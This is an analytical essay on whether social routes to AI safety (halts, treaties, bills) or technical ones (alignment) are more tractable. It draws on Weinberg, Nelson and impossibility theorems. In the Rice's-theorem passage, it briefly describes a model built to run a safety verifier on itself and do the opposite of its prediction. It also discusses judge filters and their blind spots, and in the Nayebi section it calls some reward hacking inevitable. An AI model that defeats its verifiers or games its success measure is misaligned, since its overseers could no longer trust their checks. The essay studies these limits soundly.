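# How to compare the tractability of social and technical routes to AI safety

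## The two routes and what "intractable" can mean

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including the loss of human control over AI systems. People who want advanced AI to be safe disagree about which route is more likely to succeed. Some favor the technical route of building AI that reliably does what it should, while others favor the social route of getting companies and states to slow down, set limits or stop. Each side tends to call the other's route "fundamentally intractable", often without saying what the word means. Judgments about tractability affect where researchers, donors and governments put their time and money, and if either side is right, much of the present work is wasted.

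### The two routes

The technical route means reducing AI risk through research and engineering that makes AI systems themselves safe. Much of this work is called alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims and respect the limits its developers intend. One example is Anthropic's method of training its Claude models with a written "constitution", which the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2026) described as a set of values and principles that the model consults during every training task. Another is a model audit, in which specialists examine a model, and perhaps the process that produced it, for signs of misalignment.

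The social route means reducing AI risk by changing what people, companies and states do, through norms, laws, treaties or voluntary limits. One example is the MONITOR Act, a bill from US Senator Adam Schiff that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

A treaty limiting training would go much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) provides the full text of one, drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that favours stopping. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring.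 The ban would prohibit training runs as large as the one for the existing Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. The H100 is a high-end AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. A treaty like this would create a halt, meaning an agreed and enforced stop to the development of more capable AI, for a fixed or open-ended period.

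Plenty of work belongs to both routes. Political agreements need verification, meaning ways for each party to check that the others are complying, and engineers have to provide it. Scher and colleagues, for example, want tamper-resistant mechanisms on chips, which someone has to develop. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical capability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, so that they can help assess alignment and also check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Any tally of the effort going into each route will depend heavily on where such work is counted.

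### Who holds what

Those who favour a halt mostly do so because they expect alignment to come too late. Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to solve alignment before they build superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). They would halt development until alignment is solved, and the halt could last decades. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) writes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seems determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume, but as slowly as it can without losing the race.

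People on the other side think a halt is unworkable or harmful and put their effort into alignment. In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he wanted the industry to slow down enough to steer safely, but he still described a stop or a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Only the claim of infeasibility is about tractability. Even if a halt were shown to be workable, Amodei could still oppose it on the ground that AI has great benefits and that authoritarian states must not build it first.

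Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, thinks both routes are needed. His basic reasoning in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is that safety research takes time and restraint provides it. Restraint here means deciding not to develop or deploy a technology, or to delay doing so, despite an incentive to go ahead. He wants significant effort on restraint but disagrees with advocates who would more or less give up on technical work to pursue it.

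### Five claims behind one word

In the January essay, Amodei's word "untenable" rests on several different kinds of claims, and each would take different evidence to overturn. He argued that powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment humanity invented the transistor, and that if one company holds back, others will build it nearly as fast. He also argued that authoritarian states would carry on if the democracies stopped, and that no meaningful enforcement mechanism exists to prevent them. He added that most American policymakers had rejected even export controls on chips.

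At its strongest, "intractable" means impossible in principle, because logic, mathematics or physics rules out success. Some writers say this of alignment, arguing that nobody could ever prove a sufficiently powerful system safe. On the social side, the remark about the transistor comes closest to this claim. A commenter on the anti-pause essay *AI pause will likely backfire* also complained that it assumed, without argument, that international arms control of AI was "fundamentally impossible". A flaw in the proof, or a single real example of the supposedly impossible thing, is enough to defeat a claim this strong. Such a claim is particularly hard to defend about treaties, since no law of nature stops governments from signing and keeping them.

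Most people who say "intractable" probably mean intractable in practice, which is to say possible in principle but out of reach with the time, resources or political will that anyone can expect. Often the concern is time. Lifland does not believe developers are "just a year or two away" from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. Legislation can also be too slow. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US House, is the strongest of three that Hashim and colleagues compared, yet most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which they considered a very long wait at the present pace of AI. A claim that there is too little time fails if the work finishes early or the deadline turns out to be later, so forecasts of AI progress are relevant evidence, along with news from laboratories and legislatures.

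Calling a route intractable sometimes means that there is no known plan for it. Scher and colleagues wrote that "Nobody knows how to align advanced AIs to human values". Amodei made much the same complaint about a halt when he wrote of authoritarian countries, "I don't see how we could possibly convince them to stop". A plan concrete enough for critics to attack step by step would refute this complaint. At least one exists for a halt. The draft treaty, which came out before Amodei's essay, includes thresholds, inspections and sanctions. It may well fail for other reasons, but it is wrong to object that nobody has any idea how to bring about a halt. Whether alignment has such a plan is more debatable. AI companies intend to use AI to speed up safety research, and Lifland calls their plans for this "nebulous".

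A route can also have a plan but lack people willing to carry it out. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and Carlsmith calls widespread political will the "first and most central bottleneck" to serious restraint. The technical route has had a similar problem. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from earlier in the debate, argued that aligning superhuman systems was a solvable scientific problem, but that the field was off track because the effort was too small. It cited an estimate of 300 full-time technical safety researchers.

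Claims about present will are true or false as of a particular date. Evidence against them comes from changes in the actors' behavior, which can happen quickly. Carlsmith thinks people anchor too hard on the politics they see around them, and events over the past year partly support this view. Between January and September 2026, Amodei went from calling a substantial slowdown untenable to writing that "we must slow the pace". By early December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. These changes don't show that there is the will for a halt, and the bills may not become law.

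Finally, "intractable" can mean that extra effort achieves very little. Carlsmith suspects that restraint is harder than alignment research to speed up with large amounts of AI labour, because it depends on the interests and decisions of people and institutions. The equivalent worry about alignment would be that doubling the number of researchers would mostly produce fixes that stop working on the next generation of models. Refuting either claim would require measuring what additional effort achieved.

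Measures on the same route can differ greatly in their returns. Anthropic recently delayed pretraining (the first, general stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment, according to the announcement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Lifland reports that, in a model, this delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though he thinks the model understates the effect a little. In the same group's modelling, a rule that made companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two months. Both figures are medians, and the second comes from a very wide distribution, but the claim that slowing down achieves little still fits the pretraining delay much better than the waiting rule.

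### Tractability as a ratio

People who compare causes for a living have a definition that fits this last meaning. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Tractability* defines it as the degree to which a given increase in resources would solve a problem. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want a large social impact, put a number on it. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, the measure is the percentage of the problem that one would expect to solve by doubling the resources devoted to it. Where progress is easy, doubling might cut the damage by 10 to 100 per cent; where progress is slow, it might solve only another 1 per cent. As a ratio:

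tractability = (% of the problem solved) ÷ (% increase in resources)

Defined this way, tractability comes in degrees. A problem can be far from fully solved and still be fairly tractable, if more effort would substantially reduce the risk. But we can't calculate the numerator until we define "the problem", and comparisons between the two routes tend to go wrong at this step.

### What a fair comparison needs

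A fair comparison gives both routes the same goal, deadline, resources and standard of success, but it is easy to break this rule.

*Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* grants that intractability is the most compelling argument against campaigning for a pause. It answers that achieving a pause should be easier than solving every post-alignment problem, meaning the problems that would remain even if AI systems did what their developers intended. That may be true, but by the essay's own account, a pause helps by giving people more time to work on those problems. Someone would still have to solve them, so the essay compares the difficulty of two different goals, gaining time and solving the problems.

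The same deadline must also apply to both routes. If alignment researchers must finish before superintelligence arrives, a treaty must be in force by then too, so it is not enough to argue that the public will eventually support one.

Comparisons of the two routes can easily assume unequal resources, because political will is itself a resource. Carlsmith borrows a comparison with the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million personnel and spent about $6 trillion in today's dollars, to show what humanity can do when it tries. An effort on that scale might well secure a halt, but a fair comparison would have to imagine alignment research with the same backing.

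Alek Westover, who weighs "pause" against "align" in an essay, asks of both how feasible they are and how much they would help. He also splits feasibility in two: getting people to adopt a strategy, and carrying it out. This catches a common slip. It is tempting to count the technical route as a success once a method works in one laboratory, while the social route has to win over every company and country before it counts. An alignment method protects nobody from the developers who decline to use it. (Westover's own verdict is that more alignment research is feasible but would not reduce the risk to an acceptable level.)

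Changing the standard of success partway through distorts a comparison of tractability the most. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". Lifland answers that this would take many years of slowdown, longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. In September Amodei had made a milder claim, that an extra year or two spent on alignment could "greatly reduce" the risk. Lifland could accept that claim and still be right that making the risk "very small" would take many years.

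Either route can look far easier than the other if the two are held to different standards of success. Suppose technical success means knowing with high confidence how to build superintelligent AI safely, and social success means some useful regulation. California, New York and Illinois have already enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Nobody has achieved the technical goal, so the social route looks far easier. Now suppose technical success means a useful training method, and social success means a worldwide treaty with a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. Anthropic already trains its models with a constitution and no government has signed such a treaty, so the technical route looks far easier. This difference disappears when both routes are held to the same standard, because both have met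 the modest standard and neither has met the demanding one.

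## Theories of why technical problems are easier to solve than social ones

The belief that engineering problems are easier than social ones is much older than the debate about AI. Its best-known defender was Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who helped design the first nuclear reactors and later directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre in Tennessee. He set out his argument in a lecture of April 1966, *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, and in a shorter essay that December, *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*

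### Weinberg's argument

At the time, the US government was turning from reactors and rockets to poverty, decaying cities and race relations. Weinberg expected the new problems to be much harder, partly because of the number of people involved. He said in the lecture that the backers of a technical project have to convince only a few people. Once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, it was fairly simple to set up the Manhattan Project, and Kennedy decided "almost single-handedly" to send a man to the moon. Each scientist had to choose only once whether to work on the bomb.

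Technical success is also easy to recognise. A hydrogen bomb either explodes or it doesn't. Technical failure can be just as clear, as when the United States spent about a billion dollars finding out that a nuclear-powered aircraft was too difficult to be worth pursuing. Nobody can judge with the same confidence whether social goals have been met, such as whether a city has been renewed enough or its air is clean enough.

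According to Weinberg, a social problem exists because many people behave in a socially unacceptable way. Solving it means persuading them to change, for example by having fewer babies or driving more carefully, and they usually have to give up something they want now for a later social gain. He called this work "social engineering", whether it relied on law, morals, education or organisation.

Technical problems can look easier than social ones because of how governments choose them. Weinberg mentioned in passing that before the government attacked its great technical problems, it had to identify them as solvable. Governments have to deal with poverty and crime whether or not anyone knows how to end them, so a list of big technical projects will contain more successes than a list of social ones, even if technical problems in general are no easier. Alignment is more like poverty in this respect,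 since researchers work on it because of the danger and not because it looked solvable.

Weinberg proposed looking for "technological fixes", inventions that remove a social problem, or make it easier, without first changing people's attitudes. He thought the hydrogen bomb was the nearest thing to a fix for war because it deterred leaders without making them kinder. A leader who ordered an attack now ran perhaps a 50 per cent risk of being killed himself. Weinberg's example for population growth was the intrauterine device (IUD), a contraceptive that a doctor inserts once, so a woman needs to make only one decision instead of staying motivated every day, as she must with the pill. He also borrowed the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader's idea that building safer cars would reduce traffic deaths sooner than teaching people to drive better.

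### How the forecasts turned out

Weinberg's most specific forecast was about water. Engineers would desalinate seawater with energy from very large nuclear reactors, instead of asking Californians to use less water. He started from the physical minimum of 3 kilowatt-hours of work to distill a thousand gallons, which would cost about half a cent at 0.15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cities such as Los Angeles were paying 20 to 25 cents, which left about 19 cents for equipment, operation, pipelines and the energy wasted in a real plant. He had "little doubt" that huge plants would be built on many of the world's parched coasts within ten to twenty years. He expected the first to supply Los Angeles with 150 million gallons a day, followed by another in Israel and a much larger one near Lower California.

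The forecast was wrong. According to the historian Sean Johnston, in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (2018), the Johnson administration did not pursue a plan for large nuclear desalination complexes that Weinberg had helped to develop. The Soviet Union, Japan and India did operate nuclear desalination plants, but small ones. The very cheap nuclear energy that the plan depended on did not arrive either. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, costs were rising steeply, and the 1979 reactor accident near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, had pushed nuclear power "beyond the brink of economic acceptability". Public opinion was another obstacle. Johnston recounts that Weinberg reluctantly accepted that Americans did not share his optimism about reactors.

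Nuclear desalination was always possible in principle, and it looked easy in practice because the market price was far above the physical minimum. But that gap was a poor guide to what reactors would cost to build or whether people would accept them. Weinberg had chosen desalination as a way around politics, but it turned out to need political support.

The hydrogen bomb is harder to judge because nobody can observe how the Cold War would have gone without it. In 1966 Weinberg himself called the peace it had brought "terribly fragile", though in his last decade he felt that the end of the Cold War had vindicated him.

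### What a fix leaves in place

The main criticism of technological fixes is that they move a problem or hide it. Weinberg supplied one of the best examples himself. In August 1965, harsh police treatment of a Black motorist set off a week of riots in Watts, a neighbourhood of Los Angeles. Weinberg had noticed that riots seemed to come in hot weather, so he wrote to officials suggesting air conditioners for some 150,000 slum dwellings, at a cost of about $40 million. If this had worked, it would have stopped the riots but left the racism and poverty in place, only less visible. Weinberg offered the idea as a way to gain time for deeper social change and admitted that it was superficial and "possibly heartless". He also thought, correctly, that it was easier to put filters on cigarettes than to persuade smokers to quit, but filtered cigarettes still kill people.

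The philosopher Arne Naess argued that technical fixes seem reasonable largely because people have framed the problem narrowly. Weinberg had similarly doubted that anyone would have worried so much about a future energy shortage if nuclear energy had not been available as a neat solution. The same thing could happen with AI if developers came to define "safety" as whatever their training methods can improve.

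Richard Meier, who had championed technical solutions to social problems before Weinberg did, objected to the plan for giant nuclear complexes on practical grounds. He wrote that earlier schemes of this kind had been "dismal failures" because their planners neglected "people problems" such as laws, customs, education and management.

Weinberg conceded much of this. In his December essay he wrote that technological fixes tend to be incomplete and to "replace one social problem with another", that it takes "a positive social action" to put one into effect, and that technology "will never replace social engineering". He thought technology could make hard social problems less hard and buy time for social change. (In Carlsmith's case for restraint in AI, social measures instead buy time for technical work.) To make nuclear power safe, Weinberg later proposed not only new reactor designs but also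 remote, heavily guarded "nuclear parks" in the care of a "nuclear priesthood" of specialists, a social arrangement at least as demanding as those that technological fixes were meant to avoid.

His reply to his critics was fair: social fixes have side effects too, and he thought those were worse. His examples included Marx's plan for utopia. The criticism that a fix moves the problem elsewhere applies to both routes to AI safety. An AI system that faithfully obeys its developers leaves open what they will use it for, and a ban on large training runs might push some of the work into secret projects.

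### Nelson on why know-how advances unevenly

Richard Nelson, an economist at Columbia University, asked in his 1970s book *The Moon and the Ghetto* why the United States could put a man on the moon but not improve the lives of people in its ghettos. He returned to the question in *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (2011), but *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How* (2002) explains his answer more fully.

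Money explains part of the difference. Drug companies neglect some tropical diseases, for example, because the patients are poor. But many needs remain unmet even though meeting them would be very profitable. Nelson found in earlier work that industries advance faster when the sciences they draw on are strong, but he pointed out that this leaves open why some sciences are so much stronger than others.

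He tentatively attributes the difference to how well people can experiment. In some fields, they can try a well-defined change, get quick and reliable feedback, and repeat elsewhere what worked. These fields build up a strong applied science, which inventors can use to see which paths look promising and to test ideas cheaply, as with wind tunnels for aircraft or pilot plants for chemicals. Better technology in turn makes further experiments possible.

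To improve a technology through laboratory research, researchers must be able to isolate it from its surroundings, and its performance in the laboratory must predict its performance in use. Medicine often meets these conditions. Lime juice prevented scurvy long before anyone knew about vitamins, and the discovery spread because "swallow lime juice" is an instruction that almost anyone can follow correctly. Teaching mostly doesn't meet them. Methods that succeed in an experimental school have been hard to reproduce elsewhere because nobody can specify exactly what the teacher did, every class is different, and lasting effects may take years to appear.

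Nelson thinks know-how is very hard to advance where it is mostly social and tacit (a skill that people can't fully put into words). But some purely technical problems stall for the same reason. His example is breast cancer, for which doctors were still disputing the merits of different treatments because they couldn't get clear evidence. People can also sometimes turn a social problem into a technical one. Factory automation, for example, replaced much of the work of managing people with machinery that engineers could experiment on.

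Nelson called his account speculative and supported it mainly with examples. Ohid Yaqub of the University of Sussex checked part of it more systematically in *Explaining Variation in Medical Innovation* (2015). He sorted HIV and 33 other diseases by whether researchers could safely learn from human infections and whether they had good animal models. For ten diseases, including HIV, malaria and tuberculosis, researchers had neither, and at the time of his analysis these ten had no vaccine or only a poor one, even though HIV research was receiving almost $1 billion a year. Most of the other 24 diseases had vaccines. This evidence is only suggestive, because Yaqub chose the diseases partly to fill every category, and it is easier to call an animal model good once it has led to a vaccine. Most encouragingly, he found that difficulty can change. Diphtheria, polio and yellow fever all started in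 the hardest category, but researchers developed better animal models for each of them, and vaccines followed.

### Three rules for technological fixes

In 2008 Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, a professor of science and society, published an essay in *Nature* with three rules for telling which social problems technology is likely to solve. As Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises them:

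1. The technology itself must contain most of what connects the problem to its solution.
2. People must be able to judge its effects by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research is most likely to be decisive when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists.

Vaccines meet all three conditions. A vaccine deals with almost every variable that matters for preventing the disease, so it works even in what Sarewitz and Nelson call a "notoriously dysfunctional" US health care system. Its benefits are hard to dispute, which helps doctors, schools, insurers and regulators coordinate, and has helped vaccines withstand opposition over time. The core of the technology is more than two centuries old and came from trial and error guided by folk wisdom, so researchers have had something to improve ever since. Reading instruction has no such core. No method has won lasting,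 widespread acceptance, and Sarewitz and Nelson saw no compelling evidence that teachers had become better at it, even over a century.

The rules are a rough guide at best. Isabel Almudi and colleagues, in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, argue that they are neither necessary nor sufficient for progress. Alessandro Volta, for example, invented the electric battery without a body of theory or a standard design to improve. The rules are also easy to misapply. According to Hill's *Three rules for technological fixes*, Sarewitz and Nelson used them to recommend that climate research focus on capturing carbon dioxide from the air rather than on low-emission energy. Since then, solar power has become cheap and spread around the world, while air capture still removes a negligible share of emissions.

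### The same criteria applied to AI

Neither Weinberg nor Nelson and Sarewitz were writing about AI safety, so the entries below are inferences from their criteria. A limit on frontier training (the training of the most capable models) represents the social route.

| Criterion | Technical route: alignment | Social route: a limit on frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Number of deciders | A few laboratories can develop a method, but every developer of dangerous systems has to adopt it | Fairly few at present: leading AI companies, makers of advanced chips, and the states that control them |
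| Clarity of success | Clear on a particular test; unclear for situations that nobody has tested | Clear whether a known training run exceeds the limit; less clear whether there are hidden runs, or how much safer the limit makes people |
| Existing technical core | Training methods and audits that work to some degree on current models; nothing proven for superintelligence | Licensing and inspection are familiar practices; some of the verification technology still needs development |
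| Ability to test safely before use | Good for current models; poor for systems whose failure could be irreversible | Governments can try out inspections on a small scale, but can't rehearse a worldwide halt |

Weinberg's usual ranking, in which technical problems are easier than social ones, can be reversed if we compare how many people or organizations have to act. A few dozen companies and governments could decide to limit frontier training, whereas careful driving requires millions of people to change their habits. An alignment method has to reach every developer who could build a dangerous system.

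The group may not stay small, however. The draft treaty described earlier would already apply to anyone with more than about half a million dollars' worth of chips, and it would have to apply more widely if training became cheaper. Weinberg's argument was also about more than the number of deciders. Having few of them makes an agreement easier to negotiate, but it doesn't give any of them a reason to agree. Roosevelt wanted the bomb and Kennedy wanted the moon landing, whereas under a limit on training, leaders would have to keep giving up something they want year after year, which is more like taking the pill than starting the Apollo programme.

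Weinberg's point about recognising success also fits alignment badly, because alignment has no equivalent of the bomb going off. A model that passes every test may be aligned, or it may behave well only in the kinds of situation that the testers thought of. By contrast, inspectors with access to the facts can determine whether a company has exceeded a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. This advantage is smaller than it seems, because keeping to a limit is only a means to safety. If developers learned to build more dangerous systems with less computation, every country could comply while the risk grew, so success in reducing risk is hard to recognise on both routes.

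The clearest advantage of the technical route is that it allows controlled experiments. Developers can run the same model thousands of times, change one thing and compare the results. Vaccine researchers can't do this with patients, and nobody can do it with the United States and China. But Nelson's condition still applies: laboratory results have to predict behaviour in use. With current models, developers can usually find and correct mistakes after release. With a superintelligent system they might not get the chance, so they would have to learn from weaker models, much as vaccine researchers learn from animals. Alignment could succeed as the polio vaccine did if weaker models turn out to be good stand-ins, but otherwise aligning superintelligence belongs with the HIV vaccine, among problems on which a lot of money has bought little progress.

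The social route could also become easier to test if machinery took over part of the job, as in Nelson's example of factory automation. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on chips would reduce how much governments need to trust each other, and engineers could try to break them before anyone relied on them. A little like the IUD, they would replace a promise that leaders must keep every day with a decision that is harder to reverse. Governments would still have to agree to install them.

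## Arguments that alignment is impossible or out of reach

Some writers think mathematics rules out alignment. The best known is Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, who argued in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people can't fully control advanced AI. He and Mario Brcic later published a survey of impossibility results in AI. The theorems behind such claims are mostly sound, but they prove less about alignment than people often assume. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a different argument, which uses no theorems and is harder to answer.

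### No program can check every program

In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. This is the halting problem. Rice's theorem extends the result to any property of what programs compute (as opposed to how their code is written) that some programs have and others lack. No program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

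"Never produces a harmful output" is a property of this kind. A program that only prints "hello" has it, and a program that prints instructions for making nerve gas doesn't. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply the theorem to AI in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They assume that someone has written a "judge", a function that takes an input and an output and returns true if the output is acceptable. A model is aligned if the judge approves its output for every input. They then ask whether a verifier could read the code of any possible model and correctly report whether it is aligned.

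It couldn't, because such a verifier would also solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program P and input x, and suppose we want to know whether P ever stops on x.
2. Write a new program, W, that silently runs P on x and produces a harmful output if P ever finishes.
3. If P stops, W is harmful. If P runs forever, W never outputs anything, so it is harmless.
4. The verifier's verdict on W would therefore tell us whether P stops. Turing proved that no program can do this for every P and x, so the verifier can't exist.

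Melo and colleagues also describe an adversarial version, in which the model contains a copy of the verifier. The model runs the verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicted.

All of this concerns a verifier that has to handle every possible program, including ones written to fool it. Developers choose what to build, so they only need to show that their own system is safe, and Rice's theorem doesn't rule that out. Similarly, no program can decide every statement of arithmetic, yet mathematicians still prove theorems of arithmetic. Melo and colleagues draw the same conclusion. They recommend starting with components already proved safe and combining them only in ways that preserve the proof, instead of training an arbitrary model and trying to verify it afterwards.

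Their simplest design is a filter that sends each of the model's outputs to the judge and replaces any the judge rejects with a harmless default answer. This guarantees that every output is acceptable, as long as the model always stops and produces an output to check. An ordinary neural network always stops because it performs a fixed amount of computation. An agent that runs in a loop might not, so they would add a limit on the number of steps, or a penalty that grows with running time until it outweighs any reward for continuing.

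The filter shows that provably aligned systems are possible in Melo and colleagues' sense of "aligned", but it is far from a plan for superintelligence. It works only as well as its judge, and nobody knows how to write a function that recognises harm in general. They call this the main practical difficulty. A judge that checks one output at a time could also approve a long series of steps that each look harmless but together cause a disaster.

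One weakness of the impossibility argument is that Turing's proof assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) also covers finite systems. A verifier can always reach an answer for a fixed, finite system in principle, but in the worst case the computation is unmanageable. For example, checking a network on every possible input of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, would take some 10³⁰¹ tests. But people rarely establish safety by trying every input, just as they don't add every pair of even numbers to show that the sum is always even. The worst-case result leaves open whether developers can build systems with enough structure to be verified more quickly.

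Other recent versions of the argument are more modest than they first appear. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no fixed formal verifier can certify every compliant case beyond a certain complexity, and its author treats this as a reason to develop proof-based verification. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) accepts that "narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions" but denies that any general procedure could certify alignment across open-ended uses.

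*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* makes the boldest version of the argument, using theorems by Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. That may be true, but unpredictable behaviour can still stay within limits. For example, a programmer can guarantee that a chess program will make only legal moves, even if it plays better than they do and they can't predict every move.

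Yampolskiy's claim that people can't *fully* control advanced AI has a related weakness. It may well be true, but very few safety measures come with a full guarantee. If the lack of a guarantee makes alignment impossible, it also makes a halt impossible, because inspectors couldn't be certain of finding every secret data centre.

### No rule fits all human values

Even a perfect verifier would need to know what to check for, and people disagree about what AI should do. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that there is no ideal way to combine such conflicting preferences. When there are at least three options, no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a few modest conditions at once. Two of these conditions are that no single person always determines the group's ranking, and that the group prefers one option to another whenever everyone in it does.

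Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, thought that AI might escape Arrow's theorem, because the theorem depends on restrictions that may not apply to AI systems, such as being unable to compare one person's preferences with another's. He worried more about theorems in population ethics, the branch of philosophy that asks how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved many of these. The simplest one that Eckersley describes can be illustrated with four imaginary populations:

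- In A, a million people have excellent lives, with a welfare of 100 each.
- In A+, the same million people have a welfare of 101, and a vast number of extra people have lives barely worth living, with a welfare of 1.
- B has as many people as A+, but everyone has a welfare of 2.
- C has as many people as B, but everyone has a welfare of 3.

A+ seems at least as good as A, since the original people are better off and the extra lives are worth living. B seems at least as good as A+, because it is equal and, if the extra group is large enough, that group's gain makes up for the loss to the original people. C is clearly better than B, since everyone in it is better off. But most people feel that A is at least as good as C, because no number of barely worthwhile lives could replace a flourishing population. Together, these judgments imply that C is better than itself.

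Many AI systems pursue an objective function, which scores every outcome and so ranks them all from best to worst. No such ranking can fit all four judgments. Eckersley pointed out that learning the function from human feedback doesn't help if the result is still a complete ranking, because the people giving the feedback have the same conflicting intuitions.

Eckersley didn't conclude that alignment was hopeless. He proposed giving AI systems uncertain objectives, so that they treat some comparisons as unsettled. He also proved that at least two comparisons in a cycle like this one must stay unsettled. If an AI treated only A against C as unsettled, the other three judgments would still imply that C is better. When the AI has no clear preference, it could wait, ask a human or look for a less controversial option, but Eckersley admitted that none of these was ideal.

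The impossibility theorems exclude a perfect decision rule, but people make decisions without one all the time. The US Environmental Protection Agency puts a money value on a statistical life, and Britain's National Health Service weighs years of life by their quality. Eckersley noted that the theorems apply to both measures. Arrow's theorem is about voting, so if it made alignment impossible, it would make democracy impossible too.

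I don't think this reply settles everything about very powerful AI.

A health service can correct a bad rule after a few years, but a superintelligent system might push an imperfect rule to an extreme before anyone could stop it. This risk is a good reason to build in the kind of hesitation Eckersley recommended. It doesn't show that developers can't align AI with their own aims and limits, because an AI that does modest tasks and stops when told to doesn't need a theory of how many people should exist.

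### The cost of reaching agreement

If a perfect rule is unnecessary, people and AI systems still have to agree roughly on what is wanted. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, treats this as a problem of communication and asks how much of it agreement requires. His model has these quantities:

- N is the number of agents, counting both humans and AI systems.
- M is the number of tasks, each with its own objective, such as honesty or privacy.
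- D is the size of the task space, meaning the number of different situations that can arise.
- ε is the largest disagreement that the agents will tolerate, and δ is the largest acceptable chance of failing to get that close.

The agents start with different information and exchange messages until they approximately agree on every objective. Nayebi proves that, in the worst case, the number of bits they must exchange grows at least in proportion to

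M × N² × log(1/ε)

Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Cutting the tolerated disagreement tenfold, from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, only doubles it. The bound holds even for perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power.

Nayebi also gives procedures that do reach agreement. For ideal agents, the time they take grows in proportion to D, which can be very large. A situation described by 100 yes-or-no facts, for example, has about 10³⁰ variants. Agents with limited computing power and noisy messages need far longer still. In the later version of the work, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) concludes that with many possible situations and limited samples, some reward hacking is inevitable, meaning that AI systems will sometimes exploit flaws in the measure of success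 instead of doing what the developers wanted. Rare but very harmful situations will get too little attention in training.

How serious this is depends on how many agents must agree, and on how many objectives. With ten agents (N) and ten objectives (M), M × N² is only 1,000. With all eight billion people as agents, N² alone is more than 10¹⁹. Nayebi's result therefore counts heavily against aligning AI with "all human values", but much less against aligning it with a short list of objectives. He advises reducing and prioritising the objectives, and concentrating oversight on the situations that matter most for safety. In related work he proves guarantees for a form of corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown from humans), which he places among the few objectives that remain achievable despite the main bound.

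A minimum number of bits is also hard to turn into a judgment about feasibility. Nayebi argues that training on human writing can't evade the bound, because the information has to come from somewhere. One critic granted this but pointed out that 30 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models train on) contain roughly 10¹⁵ bits, more than the network can store. Some bits are very easy to obtain, so developers may already meet a large minimum.

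### Proved impossible and presumed hard

Rice's theorem is proved, so no future discovery will produce a universal verifier. Many other claims in computer science that a problem is hard are only assumed to be true, and in October 2026 one of the most important of them turned out to be false.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle gives a list of conditions on n variables, each of which can be true or false. Every condition offers three alternatives, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the task is to find out whether any assignment satisfies all the conditions. Trying every assignment takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis is that no algorithm can do fundamentally better, meaning that for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm needs at least about 2ᶜⁿ steps.

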